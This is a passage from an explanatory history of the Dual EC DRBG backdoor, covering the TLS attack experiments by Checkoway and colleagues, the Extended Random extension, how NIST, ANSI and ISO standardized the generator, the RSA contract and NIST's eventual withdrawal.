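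The change also mattered less in practice than one would expect from the mathematics. None of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues carried out in 2014 depended on it. The closest case was OpenSSL, which uses additional input. But OpenSSL generates 32 bytes at a time to make a value that it sends publicly. This is two bytes more than a block, so the attack would have worked anyway.

### What a web server reveals

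Checkoway and colleagues studied TLS, the protocol that protects https web pages. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the server sends some random values unencrypted. These include a "server random" with 28 random bytes and a session ID of up to 32 bytes, which many servers also fill with random data. In the type of handshake the researchers attacked, the server also picks a temporary private key for a Diffie-Hellman exchange and sends the matching public key with a signature.

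If the server generates both its public random values and its temporary private key with Dual EC, the attacker can use the public values to find the generator's state. He then runs the generator to get the private key. He checks each guess by computing the corresponding public key and comparing it with the one the server sent. With the right private key, he can derive the connection's encryption keys and read the traffic. He only needs to listen to the connection, and he can carry out the attack years later from a recording.

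If a server signs with DSA, or with its elliptic-curve version ECDSA, the attacker can also recover its permanent signing key from one recorded connection. The random number k in the server's signature comes from the same generator, and anyone who knows k can compute the signing key with the equation in Young and Yung's attack. The attacker can then impersonate the server, but the signing key does not let him passively read other connections.

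### Replacing the points

The researchers did not know d for NIST's points, so they made a new point, Q′, for which they would know it. They picked a random e, computed Q′ = eP, and took d as the inverse of e. They then had to put Q′ into four TLS libraries: the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE and an option in the other two.

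Replacing a constant took a lot of work when the source code was not public. The C version of BSAFE stored three tables of multiples of each point to speed up its calculations, and the researchers had to work out each table's layout and compute new tables. The Java version came as a signed and deliberately obscured file, so they had to bypass its checks and replace the signature. Windows tested its generator against known answers that depended on the original Q, so the researchers turned off the mode that repeated these tests and wrote a program that swapped the point in memory.

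OpenSSL was open source, but its certified version of Dual EC did not work because a flaw in its self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The certification tests missed the flaw because it did not appear in test mode. This failure suggests that nobody had successfully used Dual EC in the public version, although a company could have repaired its own copy. The researchers made the obvious repair and called the result OpenSSL-fixed.

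They recorded traffic from the modified libraries and ran their attacks on the recordings. The times below are worst cases on a cluster with 16 processors. The times in the last row are derived from the row above it.

| Library | What the attacker has | Worst-case time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | Session ID and server random | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | Server random | 64 |
| SChannel | Server random from an earlier handshake | 63 |
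| SChannel | Session ID from a single handshake | 183 |
| OpenSSL-fixed | Session ID, with process number and counter known | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL-fixed | Session ID, with only the counter known | 83 |
| OpenSSL-fixed | Session ID, with process number and k bits of the counter unknown | 83 × 2^k |

### Why the times differ

BSAFE-C saves unused random bytes for later and always fetches whole 30-byte blocks. Because of this and a quirk in how it counts them, the 60 bytes formed by the session ID and server random always contain one full block and at least one byte of the next. The attacker does not know where the full block starts, so he tries 30 positions with 2^16 guesses at each. This took the cluster about two seconds.

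BSAFE-Java does not make its session ID from fresh Dual EC output, so the attacker has only the 28 bytes of the server random. A Dual EC block leaves out two of the x-coordinate's 32 bytes, and the server random leaves out two more, so he has to guess four bytes. He has up to 2^32 values to try, of which about 2^31 give points on the curve. By default, the library also puts a fixed text naming the product in each session ID, so an eavesdropper can easily tell which servers use it.

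SChannel generates its temporary private key before the server random, so an attacker can't find the key by running the generator forward from that handshake's server random. He can instead start from an earlier handshake, or from the session ID of the same handshake, which is generated before the key. But SChannel replaces the first four bytes of the session ID with their remainder modulo 20,000, which makes the second method about three times slower. SChannel also reuses the key for up to two hours, so recovering it once lets the attacker decrypt every connection that used it during that time.

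Microsoft's programmers tried to include the step that NIST added in 2007, but their code computed the new state and then ignored it. SChannel does not use additional input, so this apparent bug did not protect it. Ignoring the new state made the attacks slightly faster.

Of the four, only OpenSSL-fixed used additional input, which consists of the time in seconds, the microseconds, a counter and the process ID. The handshake reveals the seconds. If the attacker knows the counter and the process ID, he has to try about 2^20 values for the microseconds, which takes about a second. An unknown process ID multiplies the work by up to 2^15, and each unknown bit of the counter doubles it. Once he has broken one connection, he knows the counter and the process ID and can follow the server with little computation.

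Whether the attack takes seconds or hours therefore depends on details that programmers normally choose for other reasons. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that someone who plants a backdoor in a random number generator should also try to influence these details. They did not investigate whether anyone had done this with Dual EC.

### From one connection to many

For most of the libraries, the researchers estimated that the electricity for one attack would cost between $0.00001 and $1. A cluster of about 100,000 processors, which existed at the time, could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in under a second. On a website about the paper, Checkoway and colleagues say that a motivated attacker with the trapdoor could decrypt chosen targets in every case they studied. They think mass surveillance would probably be possible for BSAFE-C. For the others, it would depend on the attacker's computing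 power, the amount of traffic, and sometimes what the attacker knew about the server.

The researchers identified few exposed servers. They scanned the internet and received handshakes from 21.8 million servers, of which only 720 showed the mark of BSAFE-Java. About 2.7 million looked like SChannel, but Windows does not turn on Dual EC by default, so this count is a poor measure of how many were vulnerable. BSAFE-C, the easiest target, leaves no mark by default, so the scan could not count it.

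Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, doubted in a May 2014 talk that critics could get the information they needed for the attack. He said that he had challenged them to generate their own parameters and recover the numbers in real life, and that "No one has done it yet." Bernstein and colleagues quote him at the start of their account of the TLS experiments. Checkoway and colleagues had already described such a test on real TLS software in a paper released in April 2014.

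The researchers stress that anyone who knows d for NIST's own points could run the same attacks on BSAFE and SChannel as sold. Such an attacker would not need to reverse-engineer the software, because it already contains those points.

### Extended Random

The attacks on BSAFE-Java and SChannel take about an hour mainly because the server random is two bytes shorter than a Dual EC block. In April 2008, Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed a TLS extension that would have removed this obstacle by letting the client and server exchange up to 65,535 bytes of additional public random data. They published a revised draft, *Extended Random Values for TLS* (Rescorla and Salter, 2009), through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the TLS standard.

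An attacker who sees a full block has to test about 2^15 points instead of 2^31, and can use the extra data to confirm a guess against the next block. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* points out that testing 2^31 points is manageable for a single connection but becomes a serious burden for someone who wants to break a great many. For two larger curves in the standard, the attack is possible only with the extension. Their blocks contain 368 and 504 bits, and the server random reveals only 224, which leaves too many to guess.

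The draft gives a different reason for the longer values. The US Department of Defense had asked for them, arguing that each side's public randomness "should be at least twice as long as the security level" for "cryptographic parity". A system with 128-bit security would need 256 bits, slightly more than TLS provides.

Project Bullrun objects that "cryptographic parity" is not a common term among cryptographers and that the draft does not define it. The secrecy of a TLS connection comes from a separate secret value, which is already long enough. The public values mainly need to avoid repeating. A server with a sound random number generator could produce 10^18 of them, and the chance of any two matching would be below 1 in 10^31. Project Bullrun found no way that the extension improved security. It lists two explanations its authors had heard. The NSA may have wrongly believed that the extension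 improved security, or it may have paid for the work to make Dual EC easier to exploit.

Extended Random was one of four similar proposals between 2006 and 2010, and the IETF adopted none of them. Thomas Ptacek's timeline in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (2015) starts in August 2006, when Rescorla relayed a US government request for "extended nonces", meaning longer public random values. The repeated requests show that someone in government wanted this feature for years, which is consistent with both explanations.

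RSA Security nevertheless put Extended Random into BSAFE. Checkoway and colleagues found the code in the Java library, where a single fixed setting disabled it. When they enabled it, the server generated its server random and the extra data in one call to Dual EC, so an eavesdropper would see enough consecutive output for the fast attack. In 2014 they had no evidence that RSA had shipped a version with the feature enabled. In an earlier survey of internet traffic, clients requested it in about one of every 77,000 connections. None of the times in the table rely on Extended Random.

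Reuters reported the finding before the paper came out, and some of the press described it as a second NSA backdoor in BSAFE. The Register's *Extended Random* (2014) called the coverage overblown because the research was about attacking Dual EC. Green, who co-wrote the paper, agrees in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that the extension by itself does not weaken TLS. It helps an attacker only if the extra random data comes from a generator the attacker can predict. Green also says that Rescorla's job was to write a proposal that would not harm TLS, and that the NSA did not tell Rescorla its motives.

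According to Dark Reading, RSA replied that it had not intentionally weakened any product, and that it had removed Extended Random within the previous six months because few people used it. Its chief technologist, Sam Curry, said the company "could have been more skeptical of NSA's intentions".

In December 2017 David Benjamin, who was helping to test the new version of TLS, reported that some Canon printers failed to connect with it. The printers used BSAFE with Extended Random switched on, and RSA had given the extension the identification number 40, which the new version of TLS used for something else. Green took this as proof that RSA had shipped the feature in commercial products. Because the printers were on general sale, it also weakened an innocent explanation he had considered, that RSA might have built the feature only for US government machines.

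## How did Dual EC become a standard and stay in use after experts warned about it?

RSA could sell a library that used Dual EC by default because three standards bodies had approved the generator: NIST, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), of which ANSI is a member. Their approvals were not independent, because all three standards came from one American draft, and the NSA supplied both the algorithm and its two points.

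### One draft, three standards

Around 1998 the X9 committee, which writes ANSI standards for the financial industry, began work on X9.82, a standard for random number generation. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, later told a government advisory board in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the project made little progress at first and eventually became mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA with some help from the NSA's Canadian counterpart. The NSA contributed Dual EC and a generator based on hash functions, and NIST contributed two others.

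Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, says Dual EC first appeared in the draft in 2003. He was one of seven outside experts who examined the affair for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which published their assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

By the summer of 2003 ISO had a well-advanced draft of its own standard, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. The draft drew more than 150 comments, mostly small corrections. Bernstein and colleagues found that only the United States objected to the "whole document". The US delegation called the draft too thin and attached a 153-page replacement, an early version of X9.82 rewritten in ISO's format. The replacement contained Dual EC with the same points that NIST later published. The delegation conceded that X9.82 still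 needed work and did not yet have ANSI's approval. ISO followed the American proposal and in 2005 published ISO 18031, which included Dual EC.

Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". The stated reasons, more depth and consistency between two standards, are common in standards work, and it is unclear from the comment alone whether anyone had Dual EC in mind.

NIST presented the generators at a public workshop in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust gave the talk that covered Dual EC. He acknowledged that Dual EC was slow but argued that it offered "increased assurance." That assurance was supposed to come from the difficulty of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers had studied for years, but Dual EC doesn't provide it if someone knows d.

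NIST got special permission to post the June 2004 draft of X9.82 for the workshop and took it down afterwards. Outsiders otherwise had little chance to read X9.82, because X9 did not publish its drafts and ANSI charges for its finished standards. Kelsey later remarked that "public review" of ANSI standards was "not very public".

NIST then prepared its own version, Special Publication 800-90, with essentially the same text as X9.82. It released a draft on 16 December 2005, took public comments until 1 February 2006, and published the standard in June 2006. X9 approved its final version in 2007.

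The NIST standard lists two authors, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, both of NIST. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says that NSA co-authors appeared only in the acknowledgements, which made it hard for readers to tell whether the NSA was involved. NIST staff told the reviewers that they did not always credit individual contributors because the NSA's publication review took too long. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document from the time that named the NSA as the source of Dual EC.

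### Where Q came from

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey wrote to Johnson, "Do you know where Q comes from in Dual_EC_DRBG?" Johnson answered within half an hour that P was the curve's usual generator, G, and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Q could also be "generated like a(nother) canonical G", he wrote, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

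Anyone who picked such a private key could work out d from it. An honest designer would have thrown the key away. But every point on the curve is the public key for some private key, and Johnson's "in essence" leaves open whether anyone started from one. His second remark is more damaging, because it told NIST, twenty months before it published the standard, that the NSA had rejected deriving Q from a public rule and had forbidden him to discuss the method in public. A designer who uses such a rule never learns the private key, and outsiders can repeat the derivation to check it. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for the NSA to reject the method and forbid public discussion of it.

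Kelsey said in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then". His notes in an internal draft of X9.82 make this believable. He wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside the section on generators like Dual EC, and asked Johnson, someone called Dan or "one of the NSA guys" to look it over. Further down he added, "I'm really blowing smoke here." According to Felten, NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time and relied on the NSA for that part of the standard.

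### Certicom's patent applications

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, who took part in the ANSI discussions, understood the problem. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that held patents on elliptic-curve cryptography. On 21 January 2005, Certicom filed a provisional US patent application that fully described the trapdoor. Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* quotes the application's warning that "standardizers or implementers of the algorithm" might hold information that reveals all future output from a single output.

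Brown and Vanstone also proposed that a company or "trusted law enforcement agents" could hold the trapdoor key and use it to recover other people's encryption keys. They noted that TLS suits this purpose because the client and server begin by exchanging random values unencrypted. Nine years later, Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated attacks that used these values. The application also explained how to rule out a trapdoor by hashing an arbitrary string and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q.

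The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in the spring of 2005. On 2 February 2006 an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy. At least one person at the NSA had therefore handled a written account of the trapdoor four months before NIST published the standard. The reviewer's form does not show whether that person spoke to the designers of Dual EC, or whether the designers already knew about the trapdoor.

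The World Intellectual Property Organization published the international version of the application on 27 July 2006, a month after NIST's standard came out. It explained how the trapdoor worked, but hardly anyone read it until Tanja Lange drew attention to it in a talk in December 2013. Brown wrote a few days later that he had tried to publicise the possibility, "at first quietly: with a patent", and with a comment in a March 2006 paper. Others then publicised it much more widely, and he had expected X9 and NIST to withdraw the default points as a result.

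Certicom's European patent, granted in July 2012, covers both using the Dual EC trapdoor and avoiding it. Its US patent, granted in March 2013, covers only avoiding it. Project Bullrun found in the patent files that this was because the US patent office had ruled that the application contained two inventions and made Certicom choose one. Some observers had suspected that Certicom or the patent office had quietly removed the other claim.

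### NIST keeps the points

Kelsey recalled in 2014 that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft had reported the trapdoor to the X9 committee in 2005, two years before Ferguson and Shumow spoke about it in public. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report it. Matthew Green is less sure, and suggests in a December 2013 post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that they may have been the reason NIST's standard includes a way to generate a new Q.

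The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used these points to qualify for federal certification, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST staff told the 2014 reviewers that they had thought a backdoor unlikely and that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm. Kelsey wrote in his slides that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". He described new, verifiably random points as the "obvious choice", but at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones.

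As a compromise, NIST kept the NSA's points and added an appendix explaining how to generate others from a published seed. This "seemed adequate" at the time, according to a cryptography mailing list post signed John and apparently written by Kelsey.

In practice the standard discouraged use of the appendix. Project Bullrun quotes the standard's advice to use the listed points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required the listed points in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. The accredited laboratories that test products for this certification tested Dual EC only with the listed points. According to an announcement that a reader quotes beneath Green's post, OpenSSL's developers asked their laboratory whether they had to use the listed points, and the laboratory said they did.

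This rule was already in the June 2004 draft of X9.82, and nobody changed it when the appendix on generating new points was added. A company that distrusted the NSA's points could therefore replace them only by giving up certification, and it also had to add self-tests to its product. Felten points out that the standard required evidence that a user's own points were randomly generated but required no such evidence for the NSA's. Kelsey knows of nobody who generated their own points.

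NIST could instead have generated a new Q by a public rule and recommended it, while still allowing the NSA's Q for devices that already used it. The NSA would have got the certification it asked for, and new products would have been safe. The existing devices were a weak reason to allow the NSA's Q more widely, because two devices can communicate even if they use different random number generators. Neither depends on how the other picks its numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar point in 2007, noting that swapping one generator for another is easy.

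Richard George, the former NSA technical director, gave the agency's side in his May 2014 talk. He said he told the standards writers that nobody else would use Dual EC because "it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that they could let others use any parameters they liked. His account fits the appendix, but not the rule that denied certification to anyone who followed the appendix. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on that rule.

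### The bias papers

The first public criticism of Dual EC was that its output is slightly uneven, when it should be indistinguishable from random bits. The unevenness arises because the generator drops only 16 of the 256 bits of each x-coordinate. For each output, about 2^15 of the possible values for the dropped bits give a point on the curve, but the exact number varies, typically by about 128. Outputs with more of these valid values are more likely to occur, by a fraction of a per cent.

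Johnson had claimed only one advantage for Dual EC, assurance, and had discussed biases in its output in his 2004 talk. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper showing that the biases were worse than Johnson had said. Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest, but he thought such flaws would hardly be acceptable even in an ordinary fast generator, and that a generator based on number theory should not have them at all.

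In May 2006, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved Gjøsteen's attack and concluded that Dual EC was insecure. The simplest repair was to drop more bits, but they saw "no reasons to use this generator" even with that change.

If the generator dropped 128 bits, the typical variation would shrink from one part in 256 to one part in 2^64. Dropping that many bits would also have disabled the trapdoor, which is why Shumow and Ferguson later suggested it. Neither paper mentions this benefit in the passages that Bernstein and colleagues quote, and nobody had yet announced the trapdoor. Felten writes that the NSA urged NIST not to change the number of bits, and that the trapdoor might be the reason. NIST published the generator with its full bias and described an optional workaround in an appendix.

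NIST's 2014 compilation of public comments on the draft includes neither paper. Gjøsteen's arrived after the 1 February deadline, but NIST acted on one comment that came two days late and another, from Johnson, that came eight weeks late. NIST was still editing the draft in May. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the 2014 reviewers, found that NIST had handled questions informally and kept incomplete records, so it could not easily reconstruct why it had made its decisions.

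### The warning of 2007

Shumow and Ferguson presented the trapdoor on 21 August 2007 at the Crypto conference, in an evening session of short informal talks. NIST had revised the standard that March without changing the points.

On 15 November, Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, first published on Wired's website, brought the argument to a much wider audience. Schneier compared the secret number to a skeleton key, wrote that Dual EC was in the standard only because the NSA had championed it, and advised readers not to use it "under any circumstances". He did not claim that the NSA had the key, and wrote that it might be held by an NSA employee working alone, by someone at NIST or in the ANSI group, or by nobody. Even if nobody had it, anyone who solved this one discrete logarithm could break every product that used the standard points.

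Schneier was also puzzled. Dual EC seemed too obvious for a trapdoor, and he could not see why anyone would willingly use a generator about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

Barker replied for NIST later that month. She wrote that NIST had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers or ever would, and was therefore not withdrawing the algorithm at that point. Bernstein and colleagues quote her letter, and Felten quotes a differently worded version that gives the same reason and decision.

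### What a default does

By the end of 2007, Bernstein and colleagues write, cryptographers regarded Dual EC as "dead and gone". But NIST's list of validated generators showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries. NIST counted more than 50 certified modules, but warned the 2014 reviewers that this did not mean security products widely used it. A library can offer Dual EC as one of four generators and never run it. OpenSSL's certified version of Dual EC, for example, did not start.

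BSAFE was different because it used Dual EC by default. A company that bought the library to add encryption to a product had no reason to read a NIST publication on random numbers, let alone criticism of it. Schneier's advice could only reach people who knew which generator they were using. He doubted that anyone would choose such a slow generator, but BSAFE customers got it unless they chose a different one.

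RSA knew that Dual EC was the default in its BSAFE library, and it had a seat on the ANSI committee, some of whose members knew of the trapdoor in 2005. Green finds the default baffling because Dual EC was slow and BSAFE ran in Java programs and small devices, where speed matters. RSA could have offered Dual EC as an option to any customer who needed it. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, Green writes that RSA had not exactly hidden the default, but nobody in the cryptographic community had known about it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid for the default.

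NIST's approval also made the default easier to defend, because a vendor could say that it was using a federal standard with the exact points that certification required. NIST kept Dual EC in the new edition of the document it issued in January 2012, and the generator was still in all three standards in August 2013.

### Why a proof did not lead to withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson had proved that whoever chose the points could have kept a key, but Barker's letter asked for evidence that someone had one. No outsider could have found that evidence in the points themselves. NIST would therefore have had none whether or not the NSA held the key, so the lack of evidence was no reason for confidence.

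One NIST employee admitted to the 2014 reviewers that NIST had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Ferguson had told X9 in 2005 that Dual EC could have a trapdoor, and a 2007 proof confirmed this publicly.

NIST standardized Dual EC largely because it trusted the NSA, and the agency's record gave it some grounds to do so. In the 1970s, the NSA had been involved in changes to the Data Encryption Standard, an earlier federal cipher, including unexplained changes to its internal tables. Many people suspected sabotage, but academic researchers later discovered a new kind of attack and found that the changed tables protected against it. The cipher also ended up with a shorter key, which the NSA had advocated, and this made it weaker. NIST's staff could therefore remember a case in which unexplained constants from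 the NSA had improved security, though the shorter key showed that the agency's interests were mixed.

The way standards committees work made withdrawal even less likely. Kelsey recalls that Dual EC had a champion on the X9.82 editing committee, and that the group ignored or played down outside criticism. Felten adds that such committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that "seems harmless" when one determined member wants it. Dual EC looked harmless because it was optional, slow and one of four generators. Removing it would have upset the NSA and the users who already had it, and most of the users at risk did not know they were using it.

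A rule that banned every algorithm with a conceivable hidden weakness would leave NIST very little to standardise. Dual EC was an easier case because its critics had identified the exact number that an attacker would need, and the standard already contained a method for choosing points that nobody could have rigged. Felten suggests that NIST could have used this method in a public ceremony and published the result. He thinks that keeping the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if NIST had known that they hid no trapdoor, because the appearance of one gave people a reason to avoid the standard.

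## What confirmed the Dual EC back door, and what is still denied?

In 2007 NIST kept Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone held the trapdoor number d. The first such evidence came on 5 September 2013, when the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica jointly reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. More evidence came over the next two years from a Reuters investigation, NIST's internal emails and John Kelsey's recollections.

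### The leaked memos

In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues described a broad effort to defeat encryption. The NSA was spending more than $250 million a year on its Sigint Enabling Project, which worked with technology companies to make their products "exploitable". (Sigint is signals intelligence, or electronic eavesdropping.) In its 2013 budget request, the agency also listed influencing the standards for commercial public-key cryptography as an aim.

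Only four sentences of the report concern Dual EC, and the reporters did not name it. They described a standard that NIST adopted in 2006 and a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in it in 2007, which fits Dual EC and the work of Shumow and Ferguson. They wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA engineered the weakness. They also reported that the agency wrote the standard and pushed it on an international standards group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". One memo included the sentence "Eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor."

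The two phrases quoted from the memos are about control over the standard, and neither mentions a trapdoor. The reporters inferred that the NSA built the weakness on purpose, and they hedged that claim. The archived reference article *Dual_EC_DRBG* points out that the Times never released the memos, so nobody else can check the inference. The reporters also made at least one small mistake, writing that ISO adopted the standard after NIST did, when ISO had published its version in 2005.

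Still, there are reasons to take their reading seriously. Intelligence officials had asked the Times and ProPublica not to publish, and the news organisations removed some details before publishing. The next day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it was hardly surprising that American agencies tried to counter their adversaries' use of encryption, but complained that the stories revealed "specific and classified details" of how they did so. The office did not dispute the passage about the standard, though it did not address any other individual claim either.

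Later accounts were often less cautious. *Dual_EC_DRBG* quotes a Times sentence that names Dual EC and says without qualification that the NSA "had inserted a back door". Matthew Green, a sharp critic of the agency, was more careful in *Hopefully last post I'll ever write on* (2015), where he called the subversion "apparently confirmed" by the leaked documents and wrote that Dual EC "very likely" contains an NSA backdoor.

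### Who made the points

The newspapers' claim depends on memos that outsiders cannot read, but much of the evidence about the origin of P and Q is public. NIST released some of it in 2014. More came from two freedom of information requests, one by Matthew Stoller and Representative Alan Grayson and the other by lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

In October 2004, Don Johnson told Kelsey by email that the NSA had "kyboshed" a public method of generating Q. The email was among the documents that became public in 2014. In February 2006, Elaine Barker of NIST replied privately to Matthew Campagna of Pitney Bowes, who had commented on the draft standard. Bernstein and colleagues read her reply as further confirmation that Dual EC came from the NSA.

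Kelsey confirmed in slides from December 2013, quoted in Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), that the points came "ultimately" from "designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". In May 2014 he added that the NSA said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way".

These documents leave little doubt that the NSA produced the points, kept its method secret and blocked a safer one. They do not show that it kept the private key, d. The phrase "a secure, classified way" could equally mean that someone drew d at random, computed Q and then destroyed d, or that they stored it.

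### The RSA contract

Reuters offered an explanation of how the NSA's points got into so many products. *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer* (Menn, 2013), published on 20 December 2013, reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, citing two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division of RSA had earned in the previous year. BSAFE and RSA's other programming tools had become a small part of its business, bringing in $27.5 million of the company's $310 million revenue in 2005.

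Menn interviewed a dozen current and former RSA employees, and most of them thought the company had made a mistake. Former employees said the deal raised no alarm because business managers handled it instead of technical staff. Several people said government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure advance. "They did not show their true hand," said one person briefed on the deal. An official familiar with the standards proceedings said the NSA also cited the generator's early adoption inside the government to argue for NIST's approval.

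The NSA declined to comment. Two days later, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering into a "secret contract" to put a "known flawed random number generator" into BSAFE. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. It also said that customers could always choose another generator, and that after concerns were raised in 2007 it had relied on NIST to settle the matter. RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

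RSA does not deny taking $10 million in its statement, and the denial it does make would be true if it took the money without knowing that the generator was flawed. According to a commentary from Princeton's CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it made the deal. Nothing in Menn's report contradicts this, and some of his sources support it.

RSA's explanation for the years after 2007 is much weaker. The company wrote that it kept Dual EC "as an option" because NIST had approved it and it helped products meet federal requirements. As the Princeton commentary points out, this does not explain why RSA kept it as the default. NIST had never recommended any of its four generators as a default, and the other three were faster.

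In a speech at RSA's annual conference in February 2014, executive chairman Art Coviello blamed the NSA for tricking the company. According to *Dual_EC_DRBG*, he said that because its encryption revenue had been falling, RSA had stopped trying to lead encryption research and had trusted the guidance of standards bodies instead. He implied that RSA had seen no merit in the 2006 and 2007 papers criticizing the generator until NIST advised against using it.

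The date of the payment is also unclear. RSA says it chose the default in 2004, and Menn does not date the contract. But $10 million is 36 per cent of $27.5 million, so if the "previous year" in his comparison is 2005, the contract dates from 2006. In that case the NSA may have paid RSA to keep a default that RSA had already chosen.

Either way, the contract is evidence about the NSA's aims. If Menn's sources are right, the agency was willing to pay to get ordinary commercial customers to use Dual EC. Paying to spread a slow generator with no offsetting advantage would make little sense unless the agency could predict its output. This evidence is indirect, because a payment for distribution does not prove that the NSA held d.

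### The NSA's side

Richard George, the former NSA technical director, gave a more innocent explanation, saying the agency only wanted NIST to include its parameters so that it could use Dual EC itself. Kelsey's recollection of the NSA's request partly supports him.

George's claim that he expected nobody else to use the generator is harder to reconcile with the Reuters report. An agency that expected this had no reason to pay a company to make Dual EC the default in a general-purpose library. George may have been sincere, since he worked in the Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the NSA that protects American communications, and people there may not have known what the eavesdropping side wanted from the standard. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the agency on the payment to RSA, or on the leaked descriptions of its standards work as part of an effort to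 weaken cryptography.

The TLS experiments by Checkoway and colleagues had already met George's challenge to show a working attack. Nobody outside the NSA has shown the attack with the original points, but doing so would require d, so the lack of a demonstration isn't evidence that the attack is impractical.

The NSA has come closest to apologizing in a February 2015 article by Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Wertheimer wrote that the NSA should have stopped supporting Dual EC "immediately after security researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor", and called its failure to do so "regrettable". *Dual_EC_DRBG* reproduces the main passage of the article.

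Wertheimer regretted only that the NSA kept supporting Dual EC after 2007. Shumow and Ferguson had proved the "potential for a trapdoor", and he neither admitted nor denied that the agency had used it. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, the French newspaper Le Monde nevertheless reported his statement as an admission that the NSA had put a backdoor in the generator.

A group of critics objected to that silence in a letter, which the *Notices* printed in June 2015 and Reyzin (2015) posted online for others to sign. They argued that Wertheimer "never issues a direct denial" because the evidence was overwhelming, and accused him of misleading readers by leaving out the "challenge in finesse" and the payment to RSA.

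It is also uncertain whether Wertheimer was speaking for the agency. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, treated the article as the only official NSA statement on the matter. An NSA spokesperson then told the news site Ars Technica that Wertheimer had retired in the autumn of 2014 and submitted the article afterwards. The article did not mention his retirement.

In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, Woit argued that either the NSA had chosen the points without a backdoor and was for some reason unwilling to say so, or it had chosen them with one and was using the mathematical society's journal to mislead mathematicians. Intelligence agencies often refuse to discuss their methods even when the truth would help them, so silence alone is weak evidence. Woit replied that Wertheimer had been willing to describe how the Taliban communicated in the same journal article.

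A plain denial would not have settled much either, because an agency that held d would have good reason to issue one. The NSA could clear itself only if it had derived Q from a public rule or a recorded seed, which it could then publish for others to check. If someone instead drew a private key at random and destroyed it, the agency cannot prove that no copy survives.

### NIST withdraws the generator

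On 10 September 2013, days after the newspaper reports, NIST stated that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". The documents released since then are consistent with that statement. They show NIST staff relying on the NSA for mathematics they did not understand well, and nothing in them suggests the staff knew of a plan to sabotage the standard.

NIST also issued a bulletin that month, which "strongly" recommended that people stop using Dual EC until it had resolved the security concerns. RSA passed this advice on to its customers on 19 September. In December a White House panel on surveillance recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards".

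NIST took longer to withdraw Dual EC formally. On 21 April 2014 it published *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), which removed the algorithm, and asked for comments by 23 May. Route Fifty's *NIST drops crypto algorithm* (2014) reported that NIST based the decision on public comments and dwindling confidence in the algorithm. NIST told vendors to choose an alternative without waiting for the final text. It also said that a product that used Dual EC by default might let its owner switch to another generator.

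A second draft followed on 21 November 2014 and was open for comment until the end of the year. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* gives 24 June 2015 as the date of the final revision. That was 21 months after NIST advised against the generator and almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST had meanwhile begun a review of how it develops standards.

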